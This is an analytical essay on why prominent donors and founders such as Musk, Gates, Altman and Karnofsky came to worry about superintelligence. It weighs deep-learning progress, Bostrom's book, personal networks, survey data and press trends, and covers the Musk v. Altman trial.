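OpenAI's backers came largely from the circle that had financed AI before. *The Founding of OpenAI* summarizes an interview with Keach Hagey, who wrote the Altman biography *The Optimist* (2025). It names Musk, Thiel and Y Combinator co-founder Jessica Livingston as backers, and describes the project as a safe, non-commercial counterweight to Google. Thiel had earlier helped fund DeepMind, which OpenAI was meant to counterbalance. Another summary, *Keach Hagey recounts the January 2016 founding of OpenAI in San Francisco*, adds that the team began work in Brockman's apartment.

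### Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit went before a nine-person jury in Oakland, California, on 28 April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that he sought damages, the reversal of OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, and the removal of Altman and Brockman from their posts.

Musk told the jury that AI "could kill us all", according to Fortune. He compared it to a very clever child, whom a parent can teach to be honest and good but cannot control once it has grown up. He also traced OpenAI to his quarrel with Page, and said that Google had all the money, computers and talent at the time. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, which Musk was suing, gave that last claim some support. In pre-trial testimony, he had agreed that Google was by far the dominant player in machine learning around 2015, PC Gamer reported.

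According to AI Directory, Brockman testified that Musk was "fixated" on Hassabis, brought him up "many, many times" in the early years and once asked over dinner whether Hassabis was evil. Brockman was a defendant and benefited from making Musk look obsessive, but Musk's 2016 emails about DeepMind support his account.

Altman testified on 12 May. He rejected the charge of stealing a charity and said that the founders had opposed letting any one person, including Musk, control AGI. The letter of September 2017 partly supports him, since Brockman and Sutskever raised the same objection with Musk in it, but they also questioned Altman's reasons for wanting to be chief executive. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) described the case as a contest over whether either man could be trusted to put safety ahead of money and control.

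Altman has also given a personal motive that was of little use to either side in court. In *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he told Stratechery he had always believed that building AGI and making it a force for good would be among the most exciting and positive things anyone could do. He said this years after OpenAI had succeeded, when optimism suited his business better than fear. Still, it fits the excitement in his 2014 posts and the first line of his June plan, and he could have wanted to build AGI while also fearing it.

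Musk lost in May because he had sued too late. The verdict left the merits of his case undecided, including whether the founders had ever made the binding promise he described.

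## How much deep learning's successes explain

AlexNet, a program Sutskever helped create, won the ImageNet contest in autumn 2012. Within two and a half years, Musk, Hawking, Gates and Altman had all warned about superintelligence. Perhaps they took notice because AI had begun to work, rather than because of the books.

In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel attributed the alarm of Musk, Hawking and Gates to "apparent progress" in AI, though he added that Bostrom's book might have played a part. He recalled that people used to call him nuts when he said he was trying to build a machine with human-level abilities. By 2015 they were just as likely to ask whether Google had done it the year before, or whether Hawking thought it would kill everybody.

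### ImageNet, Atari and Go

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that people labelled by hand. From 2010 to 2017, teams competed to sort some of them into 1,000 categories after training their programs on about 1.2 million examples. A photograph labelled "strawberry" might also show an apple, so each program could give five answers per picture, and the result counted as an error only if none matched the label.

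In the ImageNet image-recognition contest, the best error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), only one team entered a deep learning program in 2012. That program, AlexNet, had an error rate of 16.4%, about ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's, and by 2014 nearly every team was using deep learning. The contest's organisers, in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), called 2012 a turning point.

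DeepMind's Atari player, which the company described in a December 2013 paper, would have been easier for a lay investor to appreciate than a program that labels photographs, in which they would have found little to fear. The same program learned seven video games with no instruction except to improve its score. It beat all earlier programs at six of them and played three better than people do, according to Khatchadourian's *The Doomsday Invention* (2015). In a boxing game it learned to pin down its opponent and punch. It was visibly less specialised than IBM's chess machine, which had beaten the world champion in 1997 but could not have played noughts and crosses. Hassabis admitted in 2015, however, that the Atari program still failed hopelessly at long-range planning.

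DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in March 2016. Programs cannot master Go by trying every possible sequence of moves. If a player has *b* choices each turn, there are about *b* to the power *d* possible sequences of *d* turns. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, in *Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016), put *b* for Go at about ten times its value for chess. At that ratio, a program looking ten turns ahead in Go must consider about ten billion times as many sequences as in chess.

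Metz and colleagues report that 200 million people watched the match online and that most researchers had expected such a win to take another ten years. Even an investor who knew nothing about Go could learn from this that experts sometimes underestimate how fast progress will be.

### The race for talent

Companies reacted to AlexNet well before the public did. Baidu offered AlexNet's creators, Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students, $12 million to join the company. Hinton turned it down and held an auction. Metz and colleagues write that DeepMind soon dropped out, Microsoft gave up twice, and Google won at $44 million, or nearly $15 million a person. Hinton stopped the auction while the bids were still rising because he and his students wanted to work for Google.

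Businessweek's *The Race to Buy the Human Brains Behind Deep Learning Machines* (2014) reported that Microsoft went from four full-time deep learning experts to 70 in three years. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, said a top expert cost about as much as a leading young American football quarterback. Fortune's *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race* (2014) reported that DeepMind had around 50 employees and no product when Google bought it. The $650 million price was about $13 million per employee.

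By 2016, companies were investing $26 billion to $39 billion a year in AI, three times as much as in 2013, according to the McKinsey Global Institute. Most of this was research spending by large technology companies. Fortune found that venture capitalists who had not heard of deep learning five years earlier had become wary of start-ups without it.

An investor could see from informed people's spending that they expected a great deal from AI, but the spending reflected hope more than fear. Zuckerberg and Schmidt ran companies at the centre of the race and thought the alarm misguided. Hinton, who knew the technology better than almost anyone, told Bostrom in 2015 that he did not expect human-level AI before 2070. He doubted that people could control it, since less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, but he expected governments to use it to terrorise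 people long before that. Progress in deep learning could draw attention to AI without persuading people that it would escape human control.

### What came first

The error rates below come from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which puts a trained person's error rate at about 5%.

| Year | Winning ImageNet error | Concern among donors and founders |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | Gates leaves superintelligence off his list of the main threats |
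| 2012 | 16.4% | Hassabis warns Musk about AI |
| 2014 | 6.7% | Musk and Hawking warn the public |
| 2015 | 3.57% | Gates and Altman state their concern; OpenAI's founders announce it |
| 2017 | 2.25% | Open Philanthropy grants OpenAI $30 million |

Alarm rose as the error rate fell, which is consistent with progress causing it. The timing is also consistent with anything else that grew between 2010 and 2017, such as the number of rich people who had talked to Hassabis or Tallinn.

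AlphaGo came too late to have caused the warnings of 2014 and 2015, Musk's gift to FLI or the founding of OpenAI. It may have sustained the concern and spread it to people who had never heard of DeepMind. Open Philanthropy announced its new priority two months after the match, but it had been moving towards that decision since the previous year.

The people who worried earliest about superintelligence did so before deep learning had achieved much. Legg, Yudkowsky and Tallinn were all concerned by 2009. Their network also helped DeepMind find its first large investor, which in turn helped it produce the Atari and Go results that later impressed others.

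The evidence on Musk is mixed. He invested in DeepMind in 2012, before the Atari paper, so that paper cannot have started his fear. But by November 2014 he was attributing his fear to the speed of progress. In a comment on Edge that soon disappeared, he wrote that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast AI was improving. He expected something seriously dangerous within five years, or ten at most. Bostrom gives no date for superintelligence, so Musk's sense of urgency must have come from elsewhere, probably from what he had seen or heard as a DeepMind shareholder.

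Hawking and his co-authors also pointed to recent progress in their 2014 article, including self-driving cars, digital assistants such as Siri and a computer's victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Fortune noted that the computer, IBM's Watson, did not use deep learning when it won in 2011. Deep learning was only part of the wider run of successes that impressed the public.

The best evidence that progress mattered comes from two meetings of scientists. Eric Horvitz's panel on the long-term dangers of AI met at Asilomar in 2009, and most of its members doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen. Bart Selman, who helped organise it, told Khatchadourian that the mood was "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". The panel also worried about raising unfounded alarm. Less than six years later, Selman spoke at the Puerto Rico conference, and almost all the attendees signed a letter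 calling for safety research.

Khatchadourian writes that a revolution built on deep learning took place between the two meetings. Stuart Russell told him that nearly every researcher Russell talked to had seen unexpected progress. In October 2014, for instance, the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio predicted that it would take at least twenty more years of research before machines could describe what a picture shows. A month later Google presented a program that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio replied that the program did not understand what it saw, but conceded that human intelligence might work the same way.

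Comparing the meetings does not isolate the effect of deep learning's successes. Bostrom's book also came out between them, and FLI had worked hard to invite people who would listen to one another. The Puerto Rico letter was milder than the idea Horvitz's panel had doubted.

### Earlier warnings

If progress in AI made the difference, the same warning should have had less effect before 2012. Several people had published versions of it by then.

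Irving Good gave the essential warning in a 1965 article that Hawking and his co-authors cited. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) describes Good as an eminent academic whose article was "largely unappreciated at the time". Good had predicted such a machine by 2000, but AI soon went through long periods of disappointment in which researchers narrowed their aims to tasks such as vision and speech.

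Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems got far more attention. He traced his fear to a 1998 conversation in a hotel bar, where Ray Kurzweil told him that people would become robots or merge with them. Kurzweil also gave Joy part of his next book, a hopeful one about near-immortality, which made Joy more uneasy. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay for *Wired*, he warned that intelligent robots, engineered organisms and tiny self-copying machines might make humans extinct. As with Musk and Hassabis, a conversation came first and a text then strengthened its effect.

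The New York Times reporter John Markoff (2000) presented Joy's 20,000-word essay as a break with the industry's usual optimism, writing that Joy was "breaking ranks". Karin (2000) reported that the essay was getting "a lot of buzz" and that Joy had discussed it on CNN and at Aspen Institute forums. Brown, a Xerox scientist, and Duguid, a social researcher, replied that Joy could see the technology coming but not the controls that might restrain it.

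Joy's warning does not seem to have led anyone to fund AI safety. He offered donors no specific project to fund. In *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (Reiss, 2003), an interview with *Wired*, he said he had written two book manuscripts since the essay and published neither. The first was a wake-up call, which he thought nobody needed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The second proposed remedies, but they did not satisfy him. Still, Gates named him alongside Musk fifteen years after the essay.

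Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* brought the idea of superintelligence to a mass audience and became a *New York Times* best-seller. Its publisher quotes Gates calling Kurzweil "the best person I know at predicting the future of artificial intelligence". Gates nevertheless dismissed Kurzweil's timetable on Australian television in 2013, which shows that the book had not made him expect superintelligence soon. Kurzweil wanted his readers to welcome superintelligence, so the book is a poor test of how they would have taken a warning.

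Yudkowsky gave a full account of the danger in 2008, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. The paper appeared in a collection that Bostrom co-edited for Oxford University Press, which also published *Superintelligence*. But it was one chapter among many on other catastrophes, and Yudkowsky had no university post. Two years later, Chalmers still found most discussion of the subject in "nonacademic circles" such as internet forums. Goertzel judged that Yudkowsky had already expressed every big idea in Bostrom's book, and that Bostrom had set them out more soberly and rigorously.

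David Chalmers's paper is the most useful comparison. Like Bostrom, he was a well-known philosopher who gave the argument a careful academic treatment, and he listed the end of the human race among the possible results. The paper attracted no wave of donors. Chalmers published it two years before AlexNet and wrote in it that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

| Work | Emphasis | Writer | Published after AlexNet? | What donors and founders did |
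|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Promise and danger | Eminent statistician | No | Nothing known |
| Joy, 2000 | Danger from three technologies | Famous technologist | No | Gates cited it in 2015 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Promise | Famous inventor | No | Gates praised Kurzweil's forecasting |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Danger | Self-taught researcher | No | Tallinn gave money after reading his other essays |
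| Chalmers, 2010 | Promise and danger | Well-known philosopher | No | Nothing known |
| Barrat, 2013 | Danger | Film-maker | Yes | Musk recommended it |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Danger | Oxford philosopher | Yes | Musk, Gates and Altman recommended it |

Chalmers, who had authority but wrote too early, and Barrat, who wrote at the right time but lacked authority, each had less effect than Bostrom, which suggests that both timing and authority mattered. Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* (2024) credits Bostrom's book, more than any other on the topic, with turning concern about AI safety from "silly" to "serious". That judgement does not show how much either Bostrom's or Barrat's book mattered compared with progress in AI.

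Seven works are too few to separate the causes. Bostrom wrote a book, while Chalmers wrote a journal article that few investors would see. By 2014, a worried donor could also give to FLI, CSER, MIRI or Bostrom's own institute, whereas Joy's readers in 2000 had almost nowhere to send money. Musk, who was already worried and had a huge audience on Twitter, also recommended Bostrom's book.

Progress and argument may also have multiplied each other's effect. To worry about superintelligence, a person has to think both that it may come soon and that it would be dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investor in 2010 saw a 2% chance of superintelligence arriving within a few decades and a 5% chance of disaster if it did. The overall chance of disaster would be 0.1%. Raising the first figure to 20% because of AlexNet would make it 1%, and so would raising the second to 50% because of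 Bostrom's book. Doing both would make it 10%. In that case, most of the increase could not be credited to either the book or the progress, because each alone would have had only a small effect.

### What the book left out

Bostrom wrote little about machine learning, the technology that was making his subject topical. Lawrence thought this "ironic", because it was driving the breakthroughs of the day, fed with huge amounts of data. He complained that Bostrom gave large sections to copying a human brain in software but did not address "this most obvious route to our AI futures".

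The book's history partly explains this. Khatchadourian writes that Bostrom was already working on a broader book about existential risks at the time of the 2009 Asilomar meeting. His chapter on AI kept growing until he moved it into a separate file, which became *Superintelligence*. Much of the argument therefore predates AlexNet, and Bostrom meant it to apply to any kind of intelligent machine.

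Goertzel observed that Bostrom and Yudkowsky think of intelligent systems as machines that maximise a reward, and DeepMind's Atari player was one. Readers who had seen it raise its score by any means it could find might easily imagine a far more capable version making paperclips. Lawrence thought this step too quick. He argued that researchers use rewards suited to particular tasks, while even the simplest human balances many conflicting goals. In his view, a machine that pursued one crude goal would be worse than people at something important, and so would not be superintelligent. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that such a machine could be superintelligent.

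An April 2026 review of *Superintelligence* quotes Bostrom's passage on Go. He wrote that the best programs had reached the level of a very strong amateur by 2012 and were improving by about one rank a year, and that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 20 months after the book came out.

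## What surveys, press records and historians show

Musk, Gates, Altman and Karnofsky are too few to show how often a book changes someone's mind about AI. In two 2020 surveys, much larger groups reported what had influenced them, and other researchers have counted newspaper articles and traced how the AI safety community grew. None of this work covered billionaires directly, but the results give a rough idea of how much books matter compared with friends, organisations and the news.

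### Open Philanthropy's survey

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed people who worked on or were interested in what it called longtermist priorities, meaning problems that could affect the very long-run future. Most chose risks from advanced AI, biosecurity or the growth of the effective altruism movement.

Open Philanthropy asked advisers in these fields to recommend people whose careers they expected to do unusual good and who had mostly come to notice since mid-2017. It invited 242 people and paid them $200 each. It reported that 217 (about 90%) replied, although the questions took most of them around three hours. Open Philanthropy knew who gave each answer.

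The first questions were open-ended. Respondents listed what had most increased the good they could expect to do, compared with people of similar ability and background, and then picked the four most important items. This produced 867 answers, including natural altruism and "my mom". Later questions asked how much each of 34 influences connected with effective altruism had helped or hindered.

Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* breaks down the credit in two ways. One leaves out individual people and gives a range across several measures, and the other includes them but relies only on the four top answers.

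| Influence | Share without individual people | Share with individual people |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 60–70% | about 40% |
| Specific people, met in person | not counted | about 30% |
| Books, blog posts and other written content | 20–30% | about 15% |
| Local groups and discussion forums | 10–20% | about 10% |

The second breakdown covers only about 38% of the 867 answers, the ones Open Philanthropy could match to a named person, organisation, work or group. Written content made up 15% of those, or about 6% of all the answers (roughly 50), and books were only some of these.

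Bostrom's writings were still among seven influences that scored well on several measures, along with the writings of Yudkowsky and Peter Singer, the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, and Bostrom's institute at Oxford. But the category for his writings covered all of them, including papers much older than *Superintelligence*. None of the 34 influences received more than 10% of the points on the measure that added up every rating.

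Open Philanthropy also asked how people had first come across effective altruism or related ideas. A friend, partner or other personal contact played some part in 79 of the 217 cases (36%). More people named a school or university class than Bostrom's work, which surprised the staff member who sorted the answers.

The sorting rules affected these counts. If a friend had only suggested reading something, the credit went to the text. By that rule, a person who bought *Superintelligence* because of Musk's tweet would count as a convert of the book. Readers who came in through the blog Wait But Why counted as converts of the blog. The book got no credit for them, although the blog's article on superintelligence drew on Bostrom and Kurzweil.

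### From students to billionaires

The typical respondent first heard of these ideas in about 2015, at the age of 20. Musk turned 44 that year and Gates turned 60, and both had established careers. The survey asked what had increased people's usefulness, and a first job or a good mentor can do that without changing anyone's beliefs. OpenAI scored well largely because it employed some of the respondents. The large share for organisations is therefore weak evidence of what convinces a donor.

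Respondents credited specific people about twice as often as written content, even though most were students when they first encountered the ideas and few can have known anyone famous. Rich donors can usually arrange to meet a book's author, so personal contact probably mattered at least as much to them, though this is an inference from a very different group.

In 2005 the technology writer James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, a small part of which founded Bostrom's institute. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, recounts as institute lore that Martin had listened to him talk about existential risk and was "blown away". If the story is true, Bostrom won over a rich donor in conversation nine years before *Superintelligence* came out.

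People who had read Bostrom and were unmoved were also not invited to take the survey, and no comparison can make up for their absence. Rose described the results as mainly "data about success stories". Executives who ignored the book are likewise missing from any count of endorsements.

### Why people misjudge their influences

Open Philanthropy asked much the same question in several ways, and many people answered inconsistently. A staff member looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about 20% had first listed one organisation, work or forum among their top four influences, but later ranked a different one above it when choosing from a printed list.

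Open Philanthropy's own ranking depended heavily on whether respondents were prompted. It came first or second when they saw its name on the list, and 13th or 15th when they had to think of influences unaided. Some may have wanted to please the organisation paying them. Open Philanthropy also suspected that people asked "did this help you?" sometimes answer the easier question "do I like this?". Readers who admire *Superintelligence* could credit it with changing their minds for the same reason.

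Gates wrote his 2023 tribute to three books without a questionnaire prompting him, but public essays have their own bias. A famous person writing partly to give advice is likely to give books too much weight, because readers can buy a book but can't arrange dinner with Musk or a private demonstration at OpenAI.

Self-reports still have some value. Open Philanthropy thought that prompts might also remind people of real influences they had forgotten, and it advised giving the different measures about equal weight. Bostrom's writings did well on many of those measures, so their ranking is unlikely to be due entirely to the wording of one question.

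### Books in the wider movement

A second survey that year, by the research group Rethink Priorities, was open to anyone in effective altruism and drew about ten times as many people. *EA Survey 2020*, by Moss, Schmiess and Reinstein, reports where 1,912 respondents first heard of the movement. Personal contacts were the most common answer at 16%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 13%. Books, articles and blog posts together accounted for 9%.

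Books did better when the question was about influence. In the section of Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* on people's experience of the movement, 21.5% named books on effective altruism among the largest influences on the good they could do, against 38.7% for personal contacts. Respondents could choose up to three influences, so these percentages are not comparable with the 9%. When asked what had changed their minds or taught them something important in the previous year, people most often chose 80,000 Hours, followed by personal contacts and books.

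This suggests that books work better on people who already have some interest than on those who have none. More committed members were also more likely to say that books helped draw them in, although they may simply read more.

The figures are very limited evidence about *Superintelligence* in particular. The movement also works on global poverty and animal welfare, and the books respondents mentioned in their comments included *Doing Good Better* and *The Life You Can Save*, both mainly about giving to charity. The sample was also skewed, since a quarter of respondents had reached the questionnaire through a link from 80,000 Hours. When Moss and colleagues removed them, the share who had first heard of the movement from that charity fell from 12.8% to about 8%.

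### Thirty years of The New York Times

Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher who had convened the 2009 panel on AI's long-term dangers, later helped measure how the press had covered AI. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched the more than three million articles The New York Times had published from January 1986 to May 2016 and extracted just over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated its outlook from pessimistic to optimistic, and marked which of a list of hopes and fears it contained. One of the fears was that humans would lose control of powerful AI systems.

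Coverage of AI rose steeply from late 2009, almost five years before *Superintelligence* and Musk's tweet and three years before AlexNet, so none of them can have started the rise. Fast and Horvitz called the cause unclear, but noted that the rise followed a revival of neural networks and a front-page story about the 2009 panel. Horvitz was not a neutral judge of his own panel's importance. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period.

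Fear of losing control of AI also grew. By the last years of the study, the share of AI articles that mentioned it was more than three times what it had been in the 1980s. The newspaper was also publishing more articles about AI, so the number mentioning this fear must have risen faster than the share.

The evidence behind this finding is thin. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of the fear of losing control of AI in thirty years, fewer than eight a year. They counted a mention even if only one of the three workers saw it. When they checked this rule on another fear, military uses of AI, it was right 81% of the time. If the error rate was the same for loss of control, about 44 of the 231 mentions were false. With numbers this small, a jump in any single year could be chance, and the series can't be used to determine whether the fear took off before or after August 2014.

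The study also did not distinguish articles that expressed fear from those that reported someone else's. In 2015, for example, the newspaper explained why "people like Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking" worried about AI. Some of the increase in fear it measured was therefore coverage of the endorsements. But the newspaper had already reported in 2009 that computer scientists were debating limits on research that might lead to a loss of human control, so the idea had reached print without Musk's help.

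Fast and Horvitz tested whether the trend went beyond one newspaper. They trained a program on the labelled paragraphs and ran it over Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. Fear of losing control rose there too, so a quirk of one newsroom is unlikely to explain the trend. But Reddit's users were reading and discussing the same headlines, so their posts are not independent evidence of where the fear came from.

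### Reviews and sales

The press noticed *Superintelligence* before Musk did. The Financial Times reviewed it on 13 July 2014 and The Guardian on 17 July. Musk's tweet on 3 August moved the subject from the book pages to the news pages, and on 5 August The Times ran a story under a headline about AI wiping out the human race. The Economist and The Daily Telegraph published reviews on 9 and 10 August, so soon after the tweet that it probably didn't prompt them. The book would have had respectful reviews without Musk's endorsement, but the endorsement brought it to people who do not read reviews.

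Its best-seller record cannot separate the two effects, because there is no earlier month to compare. The New York Times ranked the book 17th among science books for August 2014, the month of the tweet, and the American edition was not officially on sale in July.

The fullest sales figures for Bostrom's *Superintelligence* come from the University of Oxford, which had an interest in showing the book's influence. Oxford submitted *AI*, a case study on Bostrom's institute, to a national assessment that helps determine British universities' funding. It reports that by the end of 2020 the book had sold over 250,000 copies and was available in 31 languages. Oxford also stated that the book had reached over seven million people. That number matches the combined views of Bostrom's TED talk, 4.8 million on TED's website and 2.2 million on YouTube, but one person can watch a video twice, and many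 viewers will never have opened the book. The talk dates from March 2015, after Musk, Hawking, Gates and Altman had all spoken out.

Oxford claimed that *Superintelligence* had helped to make AI safety a focus for philanthropy, and cited the $114.8 million that Open Philanthropy had committed to AI risks since 2015. The university had an interest in making that claim, but Karnofsky had named the book among his reasons four years earlier, when he had no such motive. In an email that Oxford cited as evidence, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy said that Bostrom's work on "astronomical waste" had played an important part in drawing the organisation to questions about the far future. That work argues that losing or delaying the future would mean that an enormous number of possible lives were never lived. Bostrom made the argument in a 2003 paper, so some of his influence on the largest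 funder in the field did not depend on *Superintelligence*.

### A community and its money

Much of this history comes from people who took part in it. Sandberg, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute for years, wrote its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), and warned that it would be neither unbiased nor complete. Outside scholars have more distance, and they tend to explain concern about superintelligence by the groups that hold it.

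Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. In their account, effective altruists, students of existential risk and AI researchers merged into a single community, which sustains itself through online forums, careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. Its members carry its ideas into the companies, universities and policy organisations where they take jobs.

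The paper opens with an imaginary student who joins a campus society, reads *Superintelligence* there, and changes career to work on language models. The example shows a weakness in the surveys, where she would have to credit either the book or the group, even though the group gave her both the book and people to discuss it with.

The account by Ahmed and colleagues only partly explains 2014 to 2017. They set out to explain how the community develops and maintains itself, and the money they stress came from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried in 2022. Musk became worried before most of these institutions existed, after talking to a company founder.

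In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace seven overlapping movements back to twentieth-century eugenics. The movements, whose initials form the acronym, include rationalism of Yudkowsky's kind, effective altruism, longtermism, and transhumanism, which hopes to improve human beings through technology. Gebru and Torres argue that this ideology, funded by wealthy believers, drives the race to build general AI and produces both promises of utopia and warnings of extinction.

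Karen Hao, a journalist who has covered OpenAI for years, calls effective altruism "the perfect Silicon Valley ideology" in *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her book *Empire of AI* (2025). Its followers are meant to multiply the probability of an outcome by its value, so even an unlikely extinction outweighs almost everything else, and they are allowed to get rich first and give later. Hao argues that those who want to slow AI down and those who want to speed it up preach "from the same bible", since both treat general AI as more or less inevitable and want people like themselves in charge of it.

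Hao's account explains two things that a persuasive book alone does not, which are why the same few people keep appearing as donors, advisers and founders, and why fear of AI so easily led people to build it. In an email of May 2015, Altman reasoned that nobody could stop AI and so someone other than Google should build it first, which is close to the pattern Hao describes.

One objection is that the fear is older than the ideology's money. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960, decades before effective altruism, that as machines improved, "the dominance of the machine comes nearer and nearer". Gebru and Torres can reply that an old warning may still need rich believers before it affects anything, and the lack of any known funding after the warnings of 1965 and 2000 supports them.

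A more serious difficulty is that the same ideas left some people fearful and others cheerful. Kurzweil, Page and Thiel all took superintelligence seriously, and Thiel paid for the gatherings where Yudkowsky spoke, yet none of them was known for fearing it in those years. A shared ideology may explain why some rich Californians thought superintelligence possible and important, but it does not predict whether they would side with Musk or with Page.

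Money explains even less about the first donors. A grant or salary can draw a student towards a subject, and Hao reports that funding for AI safety linked to effective altruism passed $100 million a year in 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years. But Musk, Tallinn and Moskovitz were giving money, so they had no grant or salary to gain.

Karnofsky is the hardest case for the theory. He was already choosing charities by carefully estimating the good they would do when he advised donors in 2012 not to fund the Singularity Institute. Over the next few years his view of AI changed much more than his general outlook, so the outlook alone cannot explain the change. Defenders of the theory can point to the friends he had made in the field by then, though he thought they had played a relatively minor part in changing his mind.
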